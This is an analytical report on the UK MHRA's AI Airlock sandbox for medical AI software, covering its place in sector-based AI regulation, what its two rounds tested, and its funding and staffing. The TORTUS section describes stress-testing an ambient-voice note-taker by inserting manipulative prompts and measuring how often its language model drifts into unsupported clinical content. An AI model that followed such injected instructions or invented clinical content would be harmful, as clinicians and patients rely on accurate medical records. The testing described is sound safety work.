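# What the MHRA AI Airlock suggests about UK sector-based AI regulation

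## The UK's choice of sector regulators, and how government cites the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, runs a testing programme called the AI Airlock. MHRA staff work with developers of medical AI software to find where medical device law fits their products poorly. The programme opened in spring 2024, and its first round included four products.

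The Airlock is of wider interest because the UK, which has no single statute for AI, chose in 2023 to rely on sector-based regulation. The existing regulator and law of each field, such as health, finance or data protection, also cover the AI in that field. For this to work, each regulator has to notice where rules for older products go wrong, and then get them changed. The Airlock is the MHRA's attempt to find these problems, and ministers have repeatedly cited it as a success. Whether it is good evidence for the sector-based approach depends on what the MHRA has changed as a result, and on whether other regulators have the staff and legal powers to do the same.

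### The 2023 white paper and the AI bill that has not come

The Conservative government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave regulators five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it. The principles had no legal force. Regulators were to pursue them with their existing powers, though ministers kept open the option of a later statutory duty to have "due regard" to them. The government reasoned that the risk of an AI system depends on its use. The same language model can draft an advertisement or summarise a patient's notes, and a health regulator knows more about the second job than a general AI authority would. The European Union instead chose a horizontal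 law, the AI Act, which sets rules across all sectors.

In February 2024 the government asked leading regulators to publish, by the end of April, how they were putting the principles into practice. The MHRA replied on 30 April. When it launched the Airlock nine days later, the MHRA (2024) linked it to this reply, calling the pilot "a key part of that approach". The programme was therefore part of the white paper policy from the outset, and it is fair to judge the policy partly by the programme.

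Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the arrangement. Its first legislative programme promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, a much narrower measure than a horizontal law. In reply to a Commons committee, ministers also promised to support regulators' sector-specific guidance and to put the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

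As of early December 2026, the government has introduced no dedicated AI bill and has no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national legislation. The Prime Minister's Office said in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that he hopes to agree these principles through a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, telling the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

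The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has been less clear about whether the government will legislate. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted the minister as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Four days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The two statements are compatible only because neither commits the government to anything. Meanwhile, ministers have used a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a new clause in it that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Burnham has conceded that this bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

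The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the present legal landscape "patchy and confused", noted that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation, and asked for both an AI bill and a new regulator. Business Quarter reported that the government responded on 20 November by stressing the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. A witness set out the premise behind that response in evidence to the committee's inquiry, published by UK Parliament, arguing that existing statutes impose the same responsibilities whether a system is AI or a plain linear regression. The witness added the condition that the public sector still has to build the capability to apply those statutes to AI.

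A device regulator could not settle some of the committees' complaints. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps that include no statutory powers to access advanced models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a developer. These gaps concern the makers of general-purpose models. Even if the Airlock works well, it provides evidence only about AI in products that a regulator already covers.

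### The device law that the Airlock tests

The main statute is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. They apply to software as well as physical devices, provided the maker intends the software for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Such software is called AI as a medical device (AIaMD) if it uses AI. How the law treats a product depends on its intended purpose, which is what the maker says the product is for in its labels, instructions and promotional material. Two companies selling nearly identical code can therefore face different legal requirements if one makes narrower claims about what its product does.

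The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used ambient voice technology as an example in its call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025). These products transcribe a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to check. A tool that only takes dictation faces different requirements from one that influences clinical decisions, and as its tasks become more complex, a product moves into a higher risk class and needs more evidence. Language models make this distinction hard to maintain, because summarising a conversation is close to suggesting what it implies.

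Most devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. For an ordinary class I product, the maker declares that the device meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA, with no outside check before sale. From class IIa upward, the maker must obtain a certificate from an Approved Body, a private organisation that the MHRA designates to assess devices, before applying the UKCA mark for sale in Great Britain. Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark. The MHRA therefore does not approve most devices before sale. It writes guidance, supervises the Approved Bodies and acts when something goes wrong. As a result, assessors at other organisations must apply much of what the MHRA learns about AI.

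After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must monitor its safety and performance and report serious incidents. This is called post-market surveillance (PMS), and stronger PMS rules for Great Britain took effect in June 2025. PMS matters more for AI than for most devices because software can perform worse at a new hospital or after an update without any visible fault.

In Northern Ireland, EU device regulations apply under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there, and makers need a CE mark. EU law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above. When the Airlock began, a maker might therefore have been able to self-declare a product in Great Britain but have needed outside assessment to sell it in Northern Ireland. If the Airlock leads to a change in the 2002 Regulations, that change will not by itself alter the law for Northern Ireland.

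### An advisory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms test products with a regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, started the model in 2016. Some sandboxes relax rules for participating firms, while others only study how the rules apply. DSIT acknowledged that most British sandboxes are advisory, offering dialogue between regulator and innovator.

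The Airlock fits that description. Neither the MHRA's launch notice nor its *AI Airlock Background* (2025) offers participants an exemption from the 2002 Regulations, and the latter states that a "guarantee of regulatory conformity is not the objective". The stated objective is to identify regulatory challenges and, where possible, reduce the risks identified. At launch, the agency planned four to six virtual or real-world projects "through simulation". It later compared the sandbox to a spacecraft's airlock, a boundary between experimental AI and approved technology in real use. Completing the programme does not give a firm market access. The firm must still classify its device, assemble the evidence and, if the class requires it, satisfy an Approved Body.

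Firms in the AI Airlock have regular access to the people who interpret the rules, and they leave with a report they can show to funders or assessors. This may be very useful to a small company that is unsure whether its product counts as a medical device. The Approved Bodies also take part through a joint group called Team AB, which the MHRA uses to make their interpretations of the law more consistent.

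The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with Philips, OncoFlow, Automedica and Newton's Tree. To enter the second phase, a product had to have the potential to significantly benefit patients and the NHS, offer a new approach to treatment and present a regulatory problem that was ready for testing. Applications opened in June 2025, and that October the MHRA named seven manufacturers, whose products included note-taking software, cancer diagnostics and tools for interpreting blood tests. GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026) says the phase lasted thirteen months, from April 2025 to May 2026, but manufacturers selected in October can have taken part for little more than half of that time. A third phase, focused on post-market surveillance, opened for applications in October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to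 AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

### What ministers and officials claim for it

Ministers seldom say outright that the Airlock shows sector-based regulation works. They praise it for other things, mostly in press releases, so their praise needs close examination before it can count as evidence for or against the policy. The political setting partly explains what they choose to praise. In its Regulation Action Plan of March 2025, the Treasury told regulators to support growth and promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter. The Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that presses regulators to update rules and speed up approvals, backs the Airlock.

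Speed is the most common theme when the government cites the Airlock. The science minister, Lord Vallance, said in the MHRA's *AI breakthroughs drive expansion of ‘Airlock’ testing programme* (June 2025) that approaches like the Airlock were helping to "bring safe new technologies to patients quicker". In the same release, the health minister, Baroness Merron, said new money for the programme would bring tools to patients faster. By 16 October, Vallance was using the present tense, saying in the MHRA's *AI tools that could detect diseases earlier selected for next phase* (2025) that the programme "is accelerating access to potentially life-saving tools".

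The evidence in those releases does not fully support the claim of faster access. The MHRA gave no approval times and named no product that had reached patients sooner because of the Airlock. It relied on testimony from participants. Yinnon Dolev of Philips said weekly meetings with the regulator had helped in "expediting our development activities", and Aruni Ghose of OncoFlow described progress from an idea to a validated early version of the product. Both may well be right, but they were describing development, which comes before certification and long before an NHS hospital buys anything. Both also came from companies that had applied to join. To show faster access, someone would have to compare the time to market of Airlock products with that of similar products outside it.

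When discussing sandboxes in general, DSIT cited evidence that the FCA's innovation programme cut time to market by 40% compared with standard authorisation. That figure cannot simply be applied to the Airlock, because the FCA authorises financial firms itself, while the MHRA leaves most device certification to Approved Bodies and offers no certificate through the Airlock.

Claims about what regulators can learn from the Airlock are more modest and fit its design better. At the launch, Paul Campbell, then the MHRA's head of software and AI, called the programme a "fact-finding approach", and the agency expected the findings to influence UK and international guidance and its work with Approved Bodies. In October 2025 the agency added that the findings would inform recommendations to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body advising on a new framework.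 Anyone can check these claims by tracing a finding from a test into guidance or law.

A stronger version appeared around the MHRA 2030 Strategy, published on 14 October 2026. In its announcement, the MHRA (2026) promised regulation that keeps pace with AI and gives patients faster access to safe treatments. The government release *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) says the plans for devices include an adaptive framework for AIaMD and a new Centre for AI and Digital Health. It also says the MHRA is "already testing" lifecycle regulation in the Airlock. Lifecycle regulation means oversight that continues through a product's updates and use. Phase two gives some support to the claim that this testing has begun, because it included TORTUS, a class I ambient voice product, and one question was how often its developers could update their models without excessive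 process. But the phase devoted to surveillance after sale had only just opened for applications.

The last claim is that others can copy the model. In October 2025 the MHRA described its pilot reports as "a blueprint" for how the sandbox can accelerate safe AI innovation, and its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said the UK was the first country with a sandbox specifically for AI medical devices. Ministers also have international ambitions for the wider framework. Smyth (2025) told Parliament that the National Commission would make the UK the "fastest and safest place" to bring health AI to market and offer insights to other countries.

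The closest copies of the AI Airlock are the MHRA's own. On 23 November 2026 it launched the AI in Mental Health Airlock with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and technologies are worth using in the NHS. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Device law may cover some of these products and not others, so the problem of intended purpose arises again, and here it affects millions of people. The new sandbox goes further than the original in one respect, because NICE will use it to work out how to evaluate such products. That evaluation comes after device certification and can decide whether patients get to use them. The work will not affect NICE's live evaluations. Wellcome, a health research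 charity, funds the programme.

The other extension is still a plan. According to Business Quarter's *MHRA probes AI use in medicines safety* (2026), the MHRA is collecting evidence until 22 December 2026 for a sandbox on AI that predicts whether medicines are safe. The sandbox would extend the method from devices to drug development, where the AI informs a decision about a medicine and need not be a regulated product itself. Both extensions suggest that the MHRA finds the method useful, but they do not test whether a regulator with a different legal basis or less technical expertise could run a sandbox.

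The AI Growth Lab comes closer to such a test. DSIT proposed it in October 2025 as a sandbox for the whole economy and named the Airlock as a programme the Lab would complement. Unlike the Airlock, the Lab would use powers from Parliament to suspend or modify particular rules for a limited time, for firms under licence. Ministers could then make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation. DSIT proposed "red lines" that no pilot could cross, including safety provisions, fundamental rights and consumer protections. It left open whether central government or a lead regulator would run each pilot.

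One of DSIT's examples shows why the difference matters for health. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require an identifiable, registered professional to take legal responsibility for each X-ray or CT scan, including its interpretation. An AI system cannot hold that role, however accurate it becomes. Because this requirement lies outside device law, the MHRA could not let a radiology product report scans alone, however long it studied the product in the Airlock and even if it was satisfied that the product worked. Peers have worried about the opposite, that a government keen on growth would waive too much. In the Lords on 26 March 2026, Earl Russell asked whether safety duties would be beyond the Lab's reach and why ministers were so reluctant to put them in "a proper AI Bill" (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, for the government, replied that the Lab would have safeguards.

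The powers depend on legislation. In the King's Speech of May 2026, the government said it would create them through a Regulating for Growth Bill (Privacy Laws & Business, *New regulatory sandbox powers*), and a written answer published by UK Parliament confirms the plan. Meanwhile, DSIT has started with an advisory Growth Lab, which is much more like the Airlock. It announced the Lab on 8 June 2026, with legal services as the first sector and support from the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and three legal regulators, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Under the terms in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026), participants receive no approval or authorisation, and all existing legal requirements still apply.

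## What the Airlock tested, what it found and what became of the findings

The Airlock's value as evidence depends on what the MHRA learned about device law from the first two rounds, and on whether it acted on those lessons.

### How a product goes through the Airlock

About 40 developers applied for the pilot over two weeks in autumn 2024. Two reviewers assessed each application, nine applicants made the shortlist and five won places, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One of the five then went into administration and withdrew. Phase 2 drew 51 applications, about three-quarters of them from micro and small firms. This time the MHRA picked products in groups of two or three that raised the same regulatory problem, so it could compare them.

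Pilot applicants most often wanted to know whether their product was a medical device. The pilot team set that question aside because it was short of time and knew other regulatory partners were working on it. The question returned in phase 2 under the heading "scope of intended purpose".

Once a developer is admitted, MHRA staff carry out a situation assessment to establish what the product does and which rule is causing trouble. They and the developer then write a test plan with hypotheses, methods and a timetable. MHRA reviewers also conduct a gap analysis, reading legislation, standards and guidance for places where the text is unclear, out of date or a poor fit for AI. In the pilot, they had time to read only five to ten documents in depth for each problem. They defined "gap" very broadly, so a gap in an Airlock report can be anything from a loosely worded sentence in guidance to a loophole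 in legislation.

Testing takes place in up to three settings. A simulation is a workshop in which regulators, clinicians, Approved Bodies, patients and developers talk through scenarios. In virtual testing, the developer runs the product on controlled data. The third setting, "real-world" testing, is much more limited than a clinical trial. In the pilot, products ran in hospitals on anonymised patient data, and nobody used their outputs to make decisions about patients. For phase 2, the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) defines it as using retrospective or synthetic data, outside clinical pathways. Such tests can show what a product outputs when given ordinary inputs, but not whether patients do better or worse because of it.

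Only three of the seven phase 2 products went through virtual and real-world testing. The developers of the other four took part in a workshop. At the end, each developer wrote a case study. The MHRA based its recommendations on these case studies, the workshop discussions and its own gap analysis.

### TORTUS and the content nobody said

TORTUS, the ambient voice product, drafts its notes with a language model. Its maker, TORTUS AI, places it in class I on the basis that it only documents what happened. But a language model can add a symptom or instruction that nobody mentioned, and the product may then influence a clinical decision in a way its maker never claimed.

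The product has two safeguards. The Context Guardrail screens any text clinicians type into an optional box and blocks instructions such as a request to add a treatment plan. The Shell checks the draft note against the transcript and the typed text, then removes or rewrites anything those sources do not support.

TORTUS AI describes its tests in its chapter of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). Software split each note into short chunks and picked out those that the consultation did not support. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then flagged any of these that could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. If it flagged even one chunk, the whole note counted as having "drifted" from its intended purpose.

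For the virtual test, the company used simulated consultations and put a troublesome prompt in the context box of each one. For the real-world test, it built a "shadow" system that reprocessed real consultations with each safeguard switched on or off. The system did not store patient data or change the notes that clinicians received.

| Safeguards switched on | Notes with drift, virtual test | Notes with drift, real-world test |
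|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

In its programme report, the MHRA gives the real-world result as a fall from 39% to 20% with guardrails active. The full results show that The Shell was responsible for the improvement. Used alone, it reduced the figure to 17%, slightly lower than with both safeguards.

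The Context Guardrail alone appears to have helped slightly, but TORTUS AI found no statistically significant effect. The test compared the proportion of each note that had drifted, which averaged 2.9% with no safeguards and 2.8% with only the guardrail. The guardrail could rarely have an effect, because clinicians typed something into the box in only 15% of consultations, but it made no significant difference even in those. The company attributes this to real users rarely trying to manipulate the system.

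This is probably the most useful result from either round, because an assessor who saw only the virtual test would have concluded that both safeguards kept the product within its intended purpose. The Context Guardrail may still be worth having against rare, deliberate misuse, but it does not solve the problem that arises in everyday use. The MHRA concluded that developers risk preparing for attacks that seldom happen while missing the variation found in normal use.

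The 39% figure does not mean that 39% of notes contained a dangerous error. One passage that the model flagged was standard advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. That is an inaccuracy in a medical record, but it is much less serious than an invented diagnosis.

The figure also depends on a language model's judgement. TORTUS AI had hoped to develop a checklist at the workshop for clinicians to apply to the notes, but the workshop did not produce one. The company chose an automated judge partly because time was short. In the Airlock pilot, Philips also used language models to generate and help assess 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, and the MHRA warned that one model could reinforce another's errors. In phase 2, the agency concluded from NHS England's project that a language model's judgement was not a sufficient check on its own.

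The TORTUS results also contain a small inconsistency. With both safeguards on in the virtual test, the company reports drift of any kind in 10% of notes, but drift in the "other" category alone in 12%. The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same notes. The inconsistency does not affect the main finding, but an independent analyst would probably have caught it.

TORTUS AI argued that drift could take a product like its own into "Class IIa functional territory", and that intended purpose alone may be a poor basis for classification. The MHRA did not go that far. Under its existing guidance, what software does by mistake does not change its class. The agency recommended new guidance to make clear that keeping a product within its intended purpose is a continuing duty. Members of the Airlock's expert committee pointed out that nobody verifies the intended purpose of a class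 I device when it enters the market, and suggested publishing intended purpose statements so that others could at least compare them.

### What the other products added

Numan's project examined intended purpose using Nu, an AI health coach for people on the company's weight-loss programme. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product that falls outside device law. Workshop participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, but much less so when the facilitators described a future version that would explain a patient's own blood test results. Participants had given weight to wording and disclaimers when discussing intended purpose in the abstract, but when given concrete examples they judged the product by what it did. Their discussion did not produce a legal threshold.

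In the pilot, AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions by first retrieving passages from NICE guidelines. It gave no hallucinated answers to 436 questions, while a baseline model gave 23. This is good evidence that retrieval helps, but it is still compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to about 0.7%. The MHRA noted that hallucinations may be too rare to appear before a product goes on sale.

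Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a system that monitors other companies' AI devices in hospitals. The project reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and clinicians' level of experience all contributed. Two sites are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the finding shows that a monitoring system can detect it before anyone reports harm.

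Octopath, which examines digital pathology slides for cancer, exposed a problem with using pathologists' counts to judge the software's accuracy. Workshop participants heard that the software detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that molecular staining supported many of the extra detections. If the software is right, comparing it with a pathologist's count would score some of its correct answers as mistakes. The workshop used these figures to start a discussion and did not test them.

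The same caution applies to much of the Airlock's evidence. In phase 2, the MHRA helped to shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the developers carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and analysed the results. Pilot applicants had to bring their own data and testing environment if they wanted to go beyond a workshop. Most of those doing the testing had a commercial interest in the outcome. TORTUS AI, for example, tested a hallucination reduction system it had built, then concluded that developers of all similar products should consider using one.

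This matters less for finding unclear rules than it would for approving a product. A developer can show that guidance fails to answer a question even if its figures overstate its product's performance. But the figures would be a weak basis for a numerical safety standard, and the MHRA has not used them to set one.

### Following one finding into law

Most of the Airlock's recommendations concern guidance. The phase 2 report contains 31 recommendations, of which 13 are for the MHRA, and only one of those 13 explicitly calls for new law. That one concerns predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), so PCCPs are the best test of whether Airlock findings lead to changes in the rules.

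In a PCCP, the manufacturer and its Approved Body agree in advance which updates the manufacturer may make, what evidence each update requires and what result would stop an update. Without a PCCP, the manufacturer has to decide whether each update is a "significant" change that requires a new assessment. The guidance on this is old and scattered. Many firms look to newer EU documents instead of the older ones that still apply in Great Britain, and Approved Bodies often decide case by case.

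Panakeia faced this problem with PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses images of tissue samples. An updated version performed better but kept the same intended purpose, clinical claims and risk class. Current guidance was unclear on whether such an update counted as insignificant. A firm might therefore delay an improvement by cautiously submitting the whole product again, or release a change that deserved scrutiny.

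NHS England outlined a possible plan for managing changes to Safe Summarisation, its tool for writing hospital discharge summaries. The plan covered the tool's prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring system. Staff would track measures such as hallucination rates while the tool was in use, and apply the same measures to each proposed update. An update that did not meet the threshold could not go ahead.

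DeepX Health, which makes a skin cancer triage tool, showed why a list of technical changes would not be enough. A hospital could leave the software unchanged but stop asking clinicians to confirm the AI's results, and this might add more risk than retraining the model would.

Developers told the MHRA that the lack of PCCP provisions in UK law was a significant barrier to using these ideas. While the agency was writing its report, a draft of the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 appeared that included PCCP provisions, but only for devices under Approved Body oversight. This left out class I devices and general in vitro diagnostics, the lower-risk tests on samples from the body. When the MHRA last updated the report, in July 2026, it still described the regulations as a draft.

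The draft therefore excludes two of the three products the Airlock tested most thoroughly, TORTUS (a class I device) and PANProfiler (a general in vitro diagnostic). This makes some sense because a firm with no Approved Body has nobody to agree a plan with. But it leaves the maker of a widely used note-taking tool to decide alone whether a new language model is a significant change.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the Airlock with the idea. The MHRA had published guiding principles for PCCPs with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023, before the programme opened, and the draft regulations appeared before the report that recommended them. MHRA officials had the developers' findings by then and may have used them to settle details, but the agency attributes no provision to the Airlock. The stronger PMS rules similarly date from 2024, and the pilot's workshop examined requirements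 that were already being introduced. In both cases, the Airlock's clearest contribution was to show what firms would need to know to apply the new rules to AI.

### The National Commission, and the guidance still to come

The National Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use and public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The Commission also recommended staged authorisation for new AI models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain.

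The call for continuous monitoring closely matches what the Airlock found. TORTUS AI's safeguards behaved differently in use, and Octopath's accuracy varied noticeably from week to week. The MHRA says the Airlock informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which gave the programme its own chapter in its research and engagement report.

The Commission had many sources besides the Airlock. It received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). It also held public deliberation events, professional and industry roundtables and specialist working groups. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists these in its summary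 of the evidence and does not mention the Airlock by name. The Commission might well have recommended continuous monitoring without the Airlock. The Airlock added detail from working products, which consultation responses seldom provide.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out initial priorities and next steps. Acceptance commits ministers to a direction, but a recommendation must become guidance or law before firms and Approved Bodies can apply it to a device.

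Participants had made a similar complaint about the Airlock. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated phase 2, found that they were very satisfied with the programme and valued the open discussion with regulators. Their most consistent concern was that the programme had not yet led to clearer guidance and policy changes. One told the evaluators that the real value would come "when the learnings from Airlock are translated into guidance and regulation".

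They had reason to be impatient. In October 2025, the pilot report recommended guidance on controlling hallucinations, explaining AI outputs and monitoring products in use. Eight months later, the phase 2 report still recommended that the MHRA publish broad guidance on applying device law to AI. There has been some progress on synthetic data, where a report from a separate programme took up one of the pilot's recommendations. But the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, updated since the mental health sandbox opened in November 2026, says the programme is still working towards improved guidance and warns that the Airlock's reports are not formal guidance.

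Phase 3 opened for applications on the day of the government's response, and its focus on PMS follows from the earlier results. Existing PMS rules work best when a fault causes an identifiable incident. When a tool's performance declines gradually, developers still do not know exactly what to measure, how often, or how large a change should worry them. Eye2Gene, a tool for rare genetic eye diseases, has so few patients that an ordinary statistical alarm may be unreliable.

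In response to the evaluators, the MHRA has also promised to tie phase 3's outputs to specific actions by the agency, and it is inviting academics and other developers to propose solutions alongside device manufacturers.

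## Regulator capacity and the gaps between regulators

The Airlock is a small programme. Its first two rounds drew about 91 applications, produced eleven completed projects and cost the government about £2 million.

| | Pilot | Phase 2 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 40 | 51 | about 91 |
| Products admitted | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Projects completed | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Announced public funding | £1 million | £1 million | £2 million |
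| Funding per completed project | £250,000 | £143,000 | £182,000 |

The NHS AI Lab provided the pilot money in October 2023, according to *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Merron, 2025). The MHRA announced the second £1 million in June 2025.

The lower cost per project in phase 2 does not show that the MHRA became more efficient. Four of the seven products only went through a workshop, which takes much less work than months of testing, and pilot staff had to design the sandbox from scratch. The figures also leave out the staff and data that developers provided for most of the testing, and the time that Approved Bodies, clinicians and other regulators contributed. One pilot participant called the work "difficult and time consuming", though the company would have had to do it eventually.

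Although the Airlock rejected seven out of eight applicants, a good test of one product can settle a question for hundreds of firms, provided the MHRA publishes the answer, which it has been slow to do. The range of problems is harder to cover with so few projects. Phase 2 applicants named 22 kinds of regulatory challenge, and the programme took on three areas.

For phase 3, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) has given the programme £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, or £3.6 million in all. The annual sum is only a fifth higher than before, though the MHRA called it a "major funding uplift". It would pay for about eight projects a year at phase 2's average cost, or about five at the pilot's average cost. The longer funding period is more useful than the increase, because staff can now plan beyond a single financial year. Phase 2 opened for applications in June 2025 and testing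 did not begin until December at the earliest, so selection and planning took up half the year.

### What the evaluators found about time and expertise

The MHRA commissioned an outside evaluation of each round. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae held 29 interview sessions with 25 people, including developers, Airlock staff and members of Team AB. The team also observed meetings and workshops, and gave the MHRA feedback during the pilot. For phase 2, Woodnewton combined interviews and observation with questionnaires. The MHRA's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, so the "strong satisfaction" it reports is hard to interpret. Both evaluators also relied mainly on people who had chosen to take part. The complaints are more informative because they are specific and recur across the two rounds.

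Time was the main constraint. Pilot developers said the short timetable limited how deeply they could explore a problem, and some said they would have taken on more ambitious projects with more time. According to the MHRA's pilot report, Philips had to leave out an assessment of whether its product's radiology summaries were clinically accurate. AutoMedica postponed one planned test because of its cost, and had no time to compare its tool with the way clinicians look up guidelines now. Airlock staff did not review the developers' technical files or see the datasets behind the tests. The MHRA considered this reasonable, since some files did not yet exist and it was not assessing compliance. But staff therefore got less practice at scrutinising AI evidence than one would expect from the number of projects.

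In phase 2, the three products that went beyond a workshop had about five months of testing and one month of analysis. Technical experts told Woodnewton that six to twelve months of testing would be more appropriate. Participants also wanted more technical AI specialists embedded in the programme and stronger backing from senior officials. Some found that people with more regulatory expertise dominated the workshops.

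More time would not solve every problem. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that regulators had built their systems around long development times, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A developer could easily replace a model before a twelve-month test finishes. Longer projects would therefore be most useful for questions of method, such as how to measure a gradual decline in performance, because the answers apply to the next model too.

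The evaluators did find that the MHRA was learning. The Nottingham interviewees had suggested that later rounds focus on closely related problems, and the MHRA grouped its phase 2 products this way. Woodnewton found "clear evidence" that the agency had built its capability. One pilot developer said regulators usually just paraphrase the law in their guidance, but in the Airlock they could "venture into the grey".

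### Staff and money outside the sandbox

A sandbox team can identify a problem, but other people have to write the guidance, supervise the Approved Bodies and read the safety reports. The government has a weaker record of funding this wider work. The Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises ministers on regulating new technology, had recommended a long-term funding commitment so that the MHRA could create and run a framework for AI devices. In March 2025 Merron, then the responsible health minister, accepted this only "in principle", saying that the government supported "appropriate funding" for the agency and pointing to the £1 million pilot.

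Merron fully accepted the council's next recommendation, to strengthen the regulator's AI capacity, but said the MHRA was doing so "within existing resources". The reply contained no staffing target. Merron also noted that generative AI had emerged since the council's report and that officials were discussing a further review.

The phase 3 award partly addresses this by giving the MHRA three years of dedicated AI funding. But that money is for the sandbox, while the heaviest new work is likely to come from post-market surveillance. In its phase 2 report, the MHRA recommended ensuring that it has enough staff and resources for any extra surveillance. Continuous monitoring produces many more alerts than traditional incident reporting, and pilot participants feared that low-value alerts could overwhelm existing safety systems unless skilled analysts set the thresholds carefully. Ministers have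 now accepted continuous monitoring, so the MHRA will need those analysts.

The Approved Bodies will also have more to do. Seven of the 31 phase 2 recommendations are for them or for Team AB, including early discussions with manufacturers about change control plans. Because Approved Bodies are private organisations, ministers cannot simply instruct them to hire AI specialists. Merron planned to welcome applications from new Approved Bodies and to use the MHRA's guidance for manufacturers to train assessors too. Delays in that guidance therefore hold up assessors as well as firms.

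The National Commission's findings may add to their workload. It found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as class I, and that some of these may need more oversight before use. If ministers move such products into a higher class, someone other than the manufacturer will have to assess them.

*UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* reports that the MHRA plans a Centre for AI and Digital Health, has new partnerships with NHS London and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, and wants to rely more on decisions by trusted foreign regulators. Using those decisions can save staff from repeating an assessment, but it helps less with new problems that no regulator has solved.

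Universities provide some of the missing expertise. Two academic centres for regulatory science worked with the Airlock in phase 2, and the University of Birmingham's *New national Centre of Excellence in AI and digital health* describes a £1 million award for this kind of work. The Birmingham centre is separate from the similarly named one the MHRA plans. Academics can develop ways of testing AI, but the MHRA still has to make its own decisions.

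### Products and models beyond the MHRA's reach

Even a well-staffed MHRA could act only within device law. Nu, a health coach that Numan regards as a wellbeing product, shows how software could gradually come under that law. Participants in the Airlock workshop considered a version that combined blood results reviewed by clinicians, a long-term memory of the user and advice tailored to a medical condition. Each feature might carry little risk alone, but together they made the product look like a medical device.

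The memory feature is especially hard to classify, because software that remembers symptoms to make a conversation more personal may work in exactly the same way as software that monitors an illness. The MHRA warned that regulators might not notice a shift from one to the other until the product was already in wide use. It advised makers of borderline products to get in touch before deployment, but this depends on a firm recognising that its product is borderline and wanting to ask.

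For products that remain outside device law, the phase 2 report recommends "ecosystem-wide approaches" to accountability. The MHRA addressed this recommendation to "all Stakeholders", so no particular organisation has a duty to act on it.

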